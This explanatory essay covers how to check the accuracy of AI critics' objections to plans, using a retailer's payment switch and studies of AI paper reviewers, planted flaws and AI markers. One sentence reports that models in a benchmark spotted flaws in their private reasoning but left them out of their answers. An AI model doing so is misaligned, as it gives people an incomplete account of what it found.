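# How to evaluate whether an AI system's objections to a plan are accurate

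## What an objection claims and when it counts as accurate

An AI system can read a plan before anyone carries it out and list objections to it. Evaluating such a system means finding out whether the faults it describes exist and whether the problems it predicts occur. Objections are harder to mark than exam answers because a single objection often mixes a statement that can be checked today with a prediction and an opinion about what matters. The *critic* is the AI system that raises objections. The *decision-maker* is the person or body that proposed the plan and decides whether to carry it out. An *objection* is one criticism of one aspect of a plan, so a review with five criticisms contains five objections.

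Suppose a retailer plans to switch its payment system to a new provider in one weekend. A critic reads the plan and raises four objections:

- **(A)** The plan allows 6 hours to copy the database, but the last trial took 11.
- **(B)** The switch will overrun the weekend. Probability 70%; base rate 40%.
- **(C)** More than 1% of card payments will fail in the first week. Probability 20%; base rate 10%.
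- **(D)** The switch could damage customer trust.

### Facts, predictions and judgements

Objection A makes two claims of fact, one about the plan (the 6 hours) and one about the world (the 11 hours). Anyone with the plan and the trial log can settle both today. To *settle* a claim means to determine, by a criterion written beforehand, whether it is true or came true. A doesn't predict how long the copy will take on the night, although most readers will think it does. The copy may run faster then than it did in the trial.

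The two halves of A need different evidence, which a checker who has only the plan can easily forget. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks comments in peer reviews of scientific papers. The system breaks each comment into premises and sorts them by whether the reviewed paper alone can decide them. When the researchers skipped the sorting, premises that rested on general knowledge received low marks, and the system's accuracy fell from 61.8 to 58.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A checker who marked the 11 hours false because the plan never mentions them would make the same mistake.

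B and C are predictions, so even an expert can't settle B before Monday morning or C before the end of the first week. An expert who marks a prediction as plausible in advance is giving an opinion about it.

Confusing facts with predictions can cause harm. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform over a weekend. About two weeks earlier, its supplier had sent a letter saying it was confident the platform was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the British regulator's ruling on the case, found that the letter and the subcontractors' confirmations behind it consisted partly of good intentions and expectations, when the bank needed statements about work already done.

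The remaining kind of claim is a judgement that a problem matters enough to act on. The critic never states this judgement outright in A to D, but implies it by raising an objection. Suppose that in C, running both providers side by side for a week would cost £300,000 and would prevent the failures. For a retailer that would lose £2 million in a bad week, a 20% chance of failure means an expected loss of £400,000, so the precaution is worth the money. For a retailer that would lose £1 million, the expected loss is £200,000, so it is not. The critic is equally accurate in both cases. A third retailer might pay even if its expected loss were below £300,000, because it cares more about not leaving customers stranded at the till than about the money. An evaluator can check whether a judgement follows from the decision-maker's stated costs and priorities, but it is up to the decision-maker to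 decide whether those priorities are right.

D is worded as a prediction, but as it stands, no event would show it to be wrong. Almost anything "could" happen, and D includes no way to measure "damage" or "trust".

### Conditional predictions and base rates

A *probability* of 70% expresses a degree of confidence. Evaluators can test it over many cases, because about 70 in 100 of the problems to which a critic gives 70% should occur.

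B is also a *conditional* prediction. The 70% applies only if the retailer carries out the *unchanged plan*, the plan as it stood when the critic raised the objection. In symbols, P(overrun | unchanged plan) = 0.7. If the retailer reads objection A and sets aside 12 hours for the copy, the plan has changed, so an on-time finish on Sunday night doesn't show whether B was right. Plans that people change because of an objection therefore need separate treatment.

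A conditional prediction is also not enough by itself to argue against a plan. C gives the chance of a bad week if the retailer switches, but not if it stays with its old provider. If the chance were 20% either way, C could be accurate and still give no reason to stay. To argue against the plan, the critic needs to estimate the chance of a bad week under each option.

The *base rate* is how often the predicted problem occurs in comparable plans. For B it is 40%, because 40 of every 100 comparable weekend switches overran. Someone who knew nothing about this retailer should start from that figure. After reading the plan, the critic put the probability at 70%, which raises the odds from 2:3 to 7:3, a factor of 3.5. By Bayes' rule, the critic is in effect treating what it read as 3.5 times as likely to appear in a switch that overruns as in one that finishes on time. For C, the odds rise from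 1:9 (10%) to 1:4 (20%), a factor of 2.25.

The base rate depends on which past switches the critic counts as "comparable". It could use all weekend system switches, or only those whose last trial ran over its time allowance, which presumably overran more often. If the critic takes its base rate from the second group and then raises it because of the 11-hour trial, it counts the same evidence twice. The critic should therefore state which group it used next to the number.

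If critics resemble human forecasters, evaluators will probably have to ask them for base rates. Of the forecasting-tournament explanations that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses, 77% contained causal reasoning about why something would happen, but only 19% contained statistical reasoning about how often it does.

### What accuracy leaves out

An objection is accurate if its facts are right and the confidence attached to its predictions is justified. An accurate objection can still be trivial, stale or harmful to act on.

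Evaluators confuse accuracy with importance more often than with any other property. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists assess individual criticisms of research papers by answering questions in a fixed order. The scientists first decided whether a criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance. If it was at least marginally significant, they then judged whether the critic had given enough evidence. This order prevents a false criticism from getting credit for sounding serious.

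*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) has raters score critiques of short argumentative texts separately for correctness, for how central the attacked claims are, and for how far the critique refutes them. One critique attacked the claim that approval voting, in which voters may tick several candidates, frees people from strategic calculation. Four raters gave it between 0.96 and 1.00 for correctness but between 0.27 and 0.35 overall. They agreed that the critique was right and that it left the argument for approval voting largely intact. Under this rubric, a critique can also thoroughly refute its target while containing errors.

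Novelty depends on what the decision-maker already knows. If the retailer's engineers wrote the trial report, A is true but not new to them. Cooper and colleagues' raters sometimes disagreed about whether a text had already "priced in" a criticism. Raters will disagree about plans in the same way, because planners know a good deal that they never write down.

Usefulness comes apart from accuracy more sharply than one might expect. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to watch software agents at work and predict which runs would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. The researchers then let it interrupt the agents. One agent's success rate fell by 26 percentage points, while another's barely moved. Interruptions rescue some runs that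 would have failed and derail some that would have succeeded. If *p* is the share of runs that fail without interruption, *r* the share of those that interruption rescues, and *d* the share of the good runs that it derails, then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, with *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%, so the formula gives a gain of 4.5 points. If the agent failed only 40% of the time, with the same *r* and *d*, the formula would give a loss of 29 points. These rates come from interrupting software in the middle of a task and will not carry over to a board reading a review in advance, but the same arithmetic applies. A correct warning can do harm if people respond to it by disturbing plans that would have worked.

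The accuracy of the objections also doesn't determine whether to drop the plan. The retailer could accept all four objections and still be right to go ahead, for example because its contract with the old provider is about to end. Judging a critic by its overall verdict is a poor substitute for checking its objections. In peer review, even the verdicts are unstable. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same sample of papers. In each experiment, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two reviews can also make the same recommendation but name entirely different problems.

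### Hard cases

An objection can combine a true fact with a false prediction. Suppose the critic had merged A and B into one sentence: "The last trial took 11 hours, so the switch will overrun." The trial did take 11 hours, but on the night the network is quiet, the copy finishes in 5 hours, and the shops open on time.

Marking schemes disagree about how to score an objection that is partly right. Song and colleagues give a comment the score of its weakest premise. The marking rules in *PaperCritic* (2026), a project that trains AI systems to review papers, also forbid averaging across clauses, so a comment fails if any premise material to its point is false. Cooper and colleagues instead define correctness as the proportion of a critique that is right. The strict rule seems to suit factual claims better. When Song and colleagues averaged over premises instead, their system got worse at detecting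 factual errors, but it did slightly better than under the strict rule when errors of judgement were included.

For plans, it is simpler to keep the claims separate from the start. A was correct. The overrun predicted in B did not occur, and how much that counts against the critic depends on the probability it gave.

If payments run smoothly in the first week, C's 20% warning is not necessarily wrong, because the critic gave a smooth week an 80% chance. Suppose a rival had simply quoted the base rate of 10%, giving a smooth week a 90% chance. The smooth week then favours the rival by 9 to 8, which is very weak evidence. A bad week would have favoured the critic by 2 to 1, but it would not have shown that 20% was the right figure. Only a long run of outcomes can show whether the probabilities were any good.

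An objection can correctly predict a problem but give the wrong reason for it. When TSB moved its customer data to a new system over a weekend, the data copied successfully, but the service then failed online, by telephone and in the branches. The Prudential Regulation Authority traced the technical problems largely to configuration, capacity and coding. It also found that the bank had tested performance in only one of its two data centres, and so had missed a chance to catch some of the configuration faults. If a critic had warned TSB beforehand that the copy would fail and lock customers out, it would have been right that many customers would lose access but wrong about the cause. A bank that acted on that reason would have spent its effort on the data copy, which worked.

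AI forecasters may often predict correctly without identifying the causes. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on forecasting events that had already been resolved, and scored their reasoning separately from their answers. For each question, an AI system used hindsight to compile a record of the events leading to the outcome. The researchers then looked for the five most influential events in the forecaster's causal account. Without search, correct forecasts contained 5.1% of these key events and incorrect forecasts 4.7%. With search, the gap was wider, at 10.8% against 8.0%. The matching was strict, and human checkers accepted only 68% of the hindsight events they reviewed, so the low percentages mean little and noise may have narrowed the gap. Still, a correct answer was weak evidence that the system had identified the causes.

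The critic can fix this by giving the reason its own criterion. Alongside B, it can add the objection that the switch will overrun *and* the database copy will still be running after its 6 hours are up. The probability of this objection cannot exceed B's 70%, because it requires everything B requires and more.

Evaluators also have to look closely before deciding that two reasons are the same. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal*, from an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research, describes a pilot in which GPT-5 Pro compared AI criticisms of a paper with those of human experts. The comparison put agreement on a point about input costs at 90%. But the human evaluation had identified a unit-conversion error, while the AI criticism was about the wording of a question, a flaw the paper's authors had already acknowledged.

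### Making an objection checkable

Much of the craft of writing settlement criteria comes from forecasting, where people have long argued about what counts as having been right. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of asking whether Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, will "expand" to London. That could mean announcing the move, getting permission to test its cars, or carrying its first paying customer months later. "Overrun" in objection B is also ambiguous. It could mean that the copy is still running on Monday, that a shop cannot take cards, or that engineers are still fixing faults.

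A checkable objection makes one claim and states an event, a threshold, a date and a probability, and it names the person who will judge. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for a public forecasting platform, offers a good test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Hand the question to a genuine clairvoyant. If someone who could see the future still could not tell you whether the event happened, the wording needs work. B and C might pass in this form:

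| | Objection B | Objection C |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The retailer starts the switch under the unchanged plan | The same |
| Event and threshold | At least one shop cannot take card payments through the new provider | More than 1% of attempted card payments fail for technical reasons |
| Date | 06:00 on the Monday after the switch | From then until 06:00 the following Monday |
| Probability | 70% (base rate 40%) | 20% (base rate 10%) |
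| Evidence | A test payment in every shop | The new provider's transaction log |
| Edge case | Going back to the old provider during the weekend counts as an overrun | A refusal for lack of funds does not count as a failure |
| Judge | Head of internal audit | Head of internal audit |

The criteria should cover the edge cases and name fall-backs for missing evidence, even if this looks pedantic. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* mentions questions that depend on reports from a media outlet that later closes, and the risk grows with the time until settlement. The criterion for C should name the till records as a substitute in case the new provider's log is incomplete.

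Metaculus has its own staff resolve a question, not the person who wrote it. The retailer should likewise choose a judge from outside both the team that wrote the plan and the team that runs the critic. Metaculus also strongly discourages changes to a question once forecasting has opened. The retailer should similarly set its threshold before the first week's figures are in, because a threshold chosen afterwards can make C either true or false.

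Some claims are implicit and must be stated before they can be checked. The question "Has the retailer rehearsed the copy at full size?" usually presupposes that the retailer has not. Song and colleagues turn such presuppositions into explicit statements before checking them, and *PaperCritic*'s rules give no credit for wording a false premise as a polite question. If the critic does not know whether a rehearsal took place, it should give a probability that none did.

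### Rewriting objection D, and what the rewriting loses

Warnings worded like D are common in professional risk management. TSB's own list of material risks included the risk that migration would cause operational instability, weaker resilience and poor customer outcomes. All three happened, but wording like this contains no threshold or date for a judge to check.

A checkable version of D needs something countable to stand in for trust. Complaints are a reasonable candidate. By the second week after TSB's switch the bank had received over 33,000 of them, more than ten times its usual level, according to the law firm Freshfields. With illustrative numbers, D might become:

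> If the retailer carries out the plan unchanged, the customer-service log will show more than three times as many payment complaints in the 14 days after the switch as in an average fortnight of the previous six months. The probability of this is 15%, compared with a base rate of 8%. The head of internal audit will decide whether the prediction came true.

D can now turn out to be false, which is an improvement. But complaints are an imperfect measure of trust, because some customers will quietly shop elsewhere and others will complain loudly and stay. A rise to 2.9 times the usual level would not count, nor would damage that appears after six months. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" among the ways a precise question can miss the uncertainty its author had in mind, and D is now open to them. A nationwide card outage in the same fortnight would triple complaints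 regardless of the switch, and a broken complaints line would hide real anger. D also no longer implies that trust is worth protecting, so the decision-maker has to supply that judgement.

Forecasters call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a portfolio of questions in response. Metaculus similarly replaces the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power with separate questions on GDP rankings, reserve currencies and public debt. For D, the retailer could add the share of regular customers who stop buying within three months, and a survey question it already asks every quarter. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) choose the questions more systematically. They ask experts to build networks of linked forecasting questions, selected for how informative they are about a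 larger question that nobody can settle directly.

Rewriting an objection can also change its meaning by accident. Song and colleagues traced a sample of their system's mistakes to the steps that caused them. When the system had wrongly flagged a correct comment on a language-processing paper, the rewriting step was the cause in 58% of cases, because it produced a premise that added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer had written. The original wording of D should therefore stay on file beside the new one. If complaints triple, the record should show that the critic's prediction about complaints was correct and leave the question of trust open.

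## Checking objections before the outcome is known

The retailer will not know until Monday morning whether the overrun prediction in objection B is correct, but an evaluator can learn a good deal about the critic before then. Experts can grade each of its objections, or the evaluator can plant a flaw in a plan and see whether the critic finds it. Both methods are *early assessments*, judgements of an objection made before anyone knows the outcome. They suit claims of fact such as objection A better than predictions such as objection B.

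Most of the evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers. These reviews mainly concern what a paper contains and whether the work behind it was sound. Experts can therefore check more of their claims immediately than they could in a plan review, which contains more predictions.

### Precision and recall

Suppose the retailer's plan has 10 real flaws and the critic raises 8 objections. Six are correct, but two of the six describe the same flaw, so the critic has found 5 flaws.

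- *Precision* is the share of the objections raised that are correct: 6 of 8, or 75%.
- *Recall* is the share of the plan's real flaws that the critic finds: 5 of 10, or 50%.

A critic can easily raise precision or recall by letting the other fall. A critic that raised only objection A would have 100% precision and 10% recall. One that objected to every line of the plan would miss very little but would waste the retailer's week on false objections. Researchers often combine the two figures into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60% here. F1 gives false objections and missed flaws equal weight, which may not suit the retailer, since a false objection might take up an hour of an engineer's time while a missed flaw might close the shops.

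An evaluator can work out precision by checking the 8 objections, but to work out recall, they have to know about all 10 flaws, including those nobody has noticed yet.

### The first trained critics

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes language models trained to write critiques of summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts. People who checked model-written summaries with eight of these critiques found 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. When human writers had deliberately put a subtle flaw in a summary, the critiques raised the rate at which people spotted it from 27% to 45%. Both figures describe recall (how many of the flaws people found with the critiques' help), so they don't show how many of the critiques were wrong.

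OpenAI also found that the models were better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at writing a critique that named the flaw, and that the gap did not narrow in larger models. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in newer systems. It gave 14 models flawed questions that combined text and images. On average the models pointed out the flaw 33.2% of the time, and some identified it in their private reasoning but left it out of the answer. A critic that raises no objection to part of a plan may still have detected a problem there.

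In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers applied the idea to computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers trained a model, CriticGPT, on these examples. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. To adjust this balance, the researchers had CriticGPT write several critiques of the same code and chose among them with a score that included a bonus for raising more problems. Increasing the bonus caught more real bugs but also produced more false reports and nitpicks. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

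A critic's developer chooses its precision and recall from a range of possible combinations. Two critics are hard to compare if one developer asked for everything that might be wrong and the other for only the most certain problems. Invented objections matter more when they sway the person judging the plan.

### What 45 scientists found

Kim and colleagues have done the most thorough marking of AI criticisms so far. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours marking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist marked papers in their own subfield, judging correctness, then significance, then evidence, as described in the previous section. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI systems that read the pre-review manuscripts. The AI systems could also open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the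 web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites to keep them from finding the published reviews.

For each paper, the scientists also named the best and the worst of the human reviewers. The figures below are averages over papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance if correct (0 to 2) | Enough evidence, if correct and at least marginally significant | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
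| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI systems were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, has the highest significance mark and comes with enough evidence. GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on that measure, while the other two AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer.

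The ranking of the reviewers depends on what counts as success. An evaluator who cares about accuracy should use the first column, where GPT-5.2's precision is 86%, because the last column mixes accuracy with importance.

The scientists who marked the criticisms also chose the best human reviewer, so they probably favoured someone whose criticisms they had marked highly. That makes GPT-5.2's lead in the last column more impressive and its deficit in the first less serious. But each AI system could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. Human reviewers may have scored lower on significance partly because they included small remarks that a list of five would leave out. The researchers also told the AI systems to attach quotations to every point, which presumably raised their marks for evidence.

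The scientists' most common complaint about the AI criticisms, in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was that the system did not know what the field treats as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them, so GPT-5.2 had misjudged how much the omission mattered.

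In another 37 comments, the system had reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-quality study had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the paper included an equation and several lines of text on the correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to how the systems handle many files at once. When the material exceeds what a system can hold, it summarises what it has read and loses details.

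Both kinds of error are likely to occur in objections to plans too. A plan for a payment switch may refer to contracts, test logs and appendices that the critic has to consider together. A company's habits are also less likely to be written down than a scientific field's. The error rates may differ from the percentages in the table, which are for research papers and for models that now have successors.

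The study also paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 20.9% of pairs from two AI systems, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two humans. If three AI critics all object to the retailer's database copy, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people would be, because the systems may share a blind spot or a mistaken habit. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing any human reviewer had raised, yet the scientists marked 81.8% of these as correct, nearly the same share as for the rest.

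### When two experts disagree

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist marked the same criticisms independently. On correctness, the two agreed 85.8% of the time. Yet Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The chance-corrected agreement is low because the two scientists would often agree by chance. If both mark about 89% of criticisms correct, they will agree about 80% of the time even if they mark at random, because 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80. That leaves about 20 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and the scientists achieved fewer than 6 of them. Dividing the points achieved by the points available gives 0.28.

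The same figures imply roughly this split for every 100 criticisms:

| | Second scientist: correct | Second scientist: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| First scientist: correct | 82 | 7 |
| First scientist: incorrect | 7 | 4 |

When one scientist marked a criticism as wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Overall agreement was high, but it came almost entirely from criticisms that both thought were right.

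Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82. They regard the low kappa as an artefact of having so few incorrect criticisms. That is reasonable for estimating a critic's overall precision, because many individual disagreements cancel out in an average, but it is less reassuring when the aim is to identify which objections are false, for example so that the retailer can ignore them. For that purpose, a second expert should mark every objection the first rejects and a sample of those the first accepts, and the two should discuss the cases where they differ.

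Agreement on significance was lower, at 59.9% on a three-level scale. Experts judging objections to plans may well agree even less, since they also have to weigh predictions.

### Planted flaws and clean controls

An evaluator who plants a flaw in a plan can measure recall, because they know the flaw is there. They also need a *clean control*, a version of the plan without the planted flaw, to see whether the critic objects anyway. Suppose one version of the retailer's plan allows 20 hours for the database copy and another allows 6, and in both, the last trial copy took 11 hours. A critic that warns of too little time in both versions gets no credit for catching the flaw in the 6-hour version.

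*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) used such pairs to test 11 language models on requests for recommendations from a catalogue they were shown. To build each pair, one AI model wrote a request that the catalogue could satisfy and then introduced a single flaw, such as asking for a book in type larger than 12 points when the catalogue does not record type sizes. Another AI model checked the result. Nobody told the models under test to look for flaws.

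On 400 pairs of flawed and clean requests, 11 models noticed 49.45% of the flaws and raised false alarms on only 0.55% of the clean requests. That is about 2,176 detections in 4,400 attempts on flawed requests and 24 false alarms in 4,400 attempts on clean ones.

Precision depends on how common the flaw is as well as on these two rates. In the test, half of the requests were flawed, and about 99% of the alarms were justified. If only 1 request in 100 were flawed, the same rates would produce about 49 true alarms and 54 false ones in every 10,000 requests, and precision would fall to 48%. An evaluator who plants flaws in half of the test plans should therefore not promise the retailer the precision seen in the test.

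These requests are short, whereas a plan may run to a hundred pages, and even its "clean" version will contain flaws that nobody planted. A critic asked for objections will also raise more of them than an assistant asked for a book. The false-alarm rate for plan reviews is therefore likely to be far higher than 0.55%.

The breakdown by type of flaw may carry over better. The models detected 76.8% of requests that relied on information outside the catalogue, but only 10.0% of those that left out something essential. Plans often fail because of something they leave out, so omissions should have a separate set of planted flaws. That set also needs clean controls, because the AI reviewers in the *Nature* study often reported something as missing when it was there.

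*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with longer documents. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting an AI-written review alongside the human ones. To test the review system, a language model inserted flaws into copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy. Another model then judged whether the AI review had identified the flaw.

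Across 783 altered papers, the full system found 63.9% of the planted flaws, while a single prompt asking for a review found 42.9%. The full system examined each paper in five stages, each for a different kind of weakness, and then criticised its own draft. A test result therefore applies only to the set-up tested, including its instructions, so an evaluator who changes the prompt has to test again.

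The system found 76.4% of the planted correctness errors but only 44.8% of the flaws concerning a paper's significance. The stage that checked significance caught 53.2% of the significance flaws, but some of these never reached the final review. An evaluator who keeps the intermediate drafts can tell whether the critic missed a flaw or found it and later dropped it.

These detection rates do not show how many of the other points in the same reviews were wrong. The conference also surveyed authors and reviewers, and received 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also rated the AI reviews 0.22 points more likely to contain technical errors of their own and 0.38 points more likely to overemphasise minor issues. The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from the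 AI system, so their ratings are weaker evidence than checking whether each point is correct.

How realistic planted flaws are also depends on who plants them. A language model that edits one passage produces a local error, which may be easier for another language model to detect than a flaw in how two departments' schedules interact. For plans, a good approach would be to have people who know the business add flaws to new plans that derailed similar projects in the past.

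### When the answer key is incomplete

Another way to measure a critic is to compare its objections with a list of flaws that people have already found. This takes little effort, but the list is never complete, so the method marks a critic wrong when it finds a real flaw that isn't on the list. In the *Nature* study, a human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points that another reviewer of the same paper raised.

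*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The project built a system in which five AI "skeptics" look for limitations that a paper's authors have not acknowledged, and an AI advocate for the authors argues back. Its answer key came from published peer reviews and from later papers that criticised the work. By that key, the system's precision was 40.3%. The researchers then examined 100 of the objections that matched nothing in the key:

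| What the unmatched objection turned out to be | Share |
|---|---|
| A real limitation, described more narrowly than in the key | 40% |
| A real limitation that nobody had recorded | 27% |
| A limitation the paper already acknowledged | 20% |
| Wrong | 13% |

So 67% of the apparent false positives were not errors. Applying that share to the 59.7% of objections that had no match raises the estimated precision from about 40% to about 80%. Including objections that repeat what the paper already admits, which are accurate but not new, would raise it to about 92%.

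The researchers were judging their own system, and they acknowledge the risk of bias, especially for the limitations that nobody had recorded. If all of those are counted as wrong, precision is still about 64%, more than 20 points higher than when measured against the answer key.

The key was also unfair because some of its limitations seemed impossible to identify from the paper alone. The researchers looked at 50 that none of the tested systems had found, and judged that 42% required outside knowledge, such as later work. A list of a plan's flaws written after the project has failed will also include problems that nobody could have seen in the plan, and these will make the critic's recall look worse than it was.

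Planted flaws can cause the same trouble if the evaluator counts every objection to anything else as a false alarm. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in a set of source passages, had AI models answer questions from the altered passages, and asked AI judges to check the answers against the originals. The answer key recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted falsehood, so any objection to an answer that didn't repeat it counted as a false positive.

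A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false positives and found no actual false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different, real error, in 2 the key was wrong, and 1 was unclear. One answer, for example, avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the agency with an accounting rule that the source attributed to another body.

Although none were found in 25 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%, since a rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3 divided by the number of cases. The cases were a targeted selection checked by only one reviewer, so they are better evidence of what caused the apparent errors than of how common false alarms are. Checking an answer against a few passages is also a more clear-cut task than criticising a plan.

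An evaluator should treat an objection that matches nothing in the answer key as not yet graded. Experts should check a random sample of these objections before the evaluator reports precision.

### Correcting for an imperfect AI marker

Expert marking is slow, so researchers increasingly have an AI system do it. Kim and colleagues turned their study into PeerReview Bench, a set of 78 papers for testing new AI reviewers. An AI marker judges each reviewer's criticisms using the scientists' three questions. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that the marker rates fully positive, and recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises.

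| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |

The newer model in each family is not clearly better. GPT-5.4 raised fewer points per paper than GPT-5.2 and had higher precision but lower recall, as one would expect from a more cautious reviewer. When it could raise up to 15 points instead of 5, its recall rose to 42.3% and its precision stayed about the same, at 95.5%. The limit therefore explains part of its low recall.

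The precision column needs caution because the AI marker's figures can differ widely from the scientists' ratings. The scientists had rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the AI marker's figure was 88.9%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two figures were close, at 50.2% and 53.4%.

The researchers had checked their candidate markers against the scientists. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. But the scientists marked about 89% of those criticisms correct, so a marker that always answered "correct" would have done as well. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a marker can recognise a false objection.

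Two other figures are more informative. Suppose the marker's task is to flag a certain kind of case. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of the other cases that it correctly leaves alone. With both figures, an evaluator can correct the overall rate using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

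Kim and colleagues used the formula for the overlap between reviewers. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so an AI judge decided whether each pair made the same point. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, the judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. If such a judge reports that 10% of pairs match, the corrected rate is

(0.10 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.068 / 0.839 ≈ 8.1%.

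Of 1,000 pairs, 81 really match. The judge finds about 71 of these and wrongly matches about 29 of the other 919, which together make the 100 matches it reports.

The correction matters most when the true rate is low. For the 3.4% overlap between human reviewers, the judge must have reported about 6%, and about half of those matches were mistakes. If the judge's specificity were 95.8%, one point lower than estimated, the corrected overlap would be about 2.2%. A check on 164 pairs cannot measure specificity that precisely. The published interval for the overlap between human and AI reviewers, which accounts for this uncertainty, runs from 0.3% to 9.0%.

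The figures of 87.1% and 96.8% describe how well the judge recognises matching criticisms, so they cannot be reused for a marker that decides whether objections are accurate. Adjusting that marker's results for its errors requires experts to mark a sample of the same kind of objections, with enough false ones to measure how often the marker identifies them.

The formula also assumes that the marker makes errors at the same rate for every critic. If it does, its errors can shrink the difference between two critics but never widen it. On PeerReview Bench, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were 10 points apart in the scientists' marks but 36 points apart in the AI marker's. The benchmark has four fewer papers than the original study, which is unlikely to explain such a large change. The marker was probably more lenient towards one critic than the other, so each critic needs its own expert-marked sample.

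An AI marker is probably about as strict with objections from its own model as with others when it can check the claims against a source. Selvam and Ghosh had three models judge the same answers, including some of their own. Judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch the planted error when their own model had written the answer, a difference well within the margin of error. The result may not hold for judgements of importance, where there is no text to compare.

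Even a perfect correction repairs only the overall rate. It cannot identify which objections the marker got wrong.

### Whether the factors a critic names are decisive

Critics often add a claim about their own reasoning, such as "the plan depends on whether the copy finishes in time". An expert can check how long the copy takes, but not whether that time led the critic to its 70% estimate.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied a related question about forecasts in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They asked models to name the *cruxes* of a forecast in advance, meaning the questions on which repeated forecasts by the same system disagree and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They then had a model make the forecast many times and extracted the points on which the forecasts disagreed.

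The researchers compared the cruxes that models predicted with those on which the forecasts later split. They grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and measured how many groups contained both kinds. As a baseline, they did the same after shuffling the labels showing which kind each crux was. For 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For 15 Metaculus questions, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The predicted cruxes were thus mostly about different matters from the later ones. Before one basketball game, for example, a model listed free-throw performance as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts disagreed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

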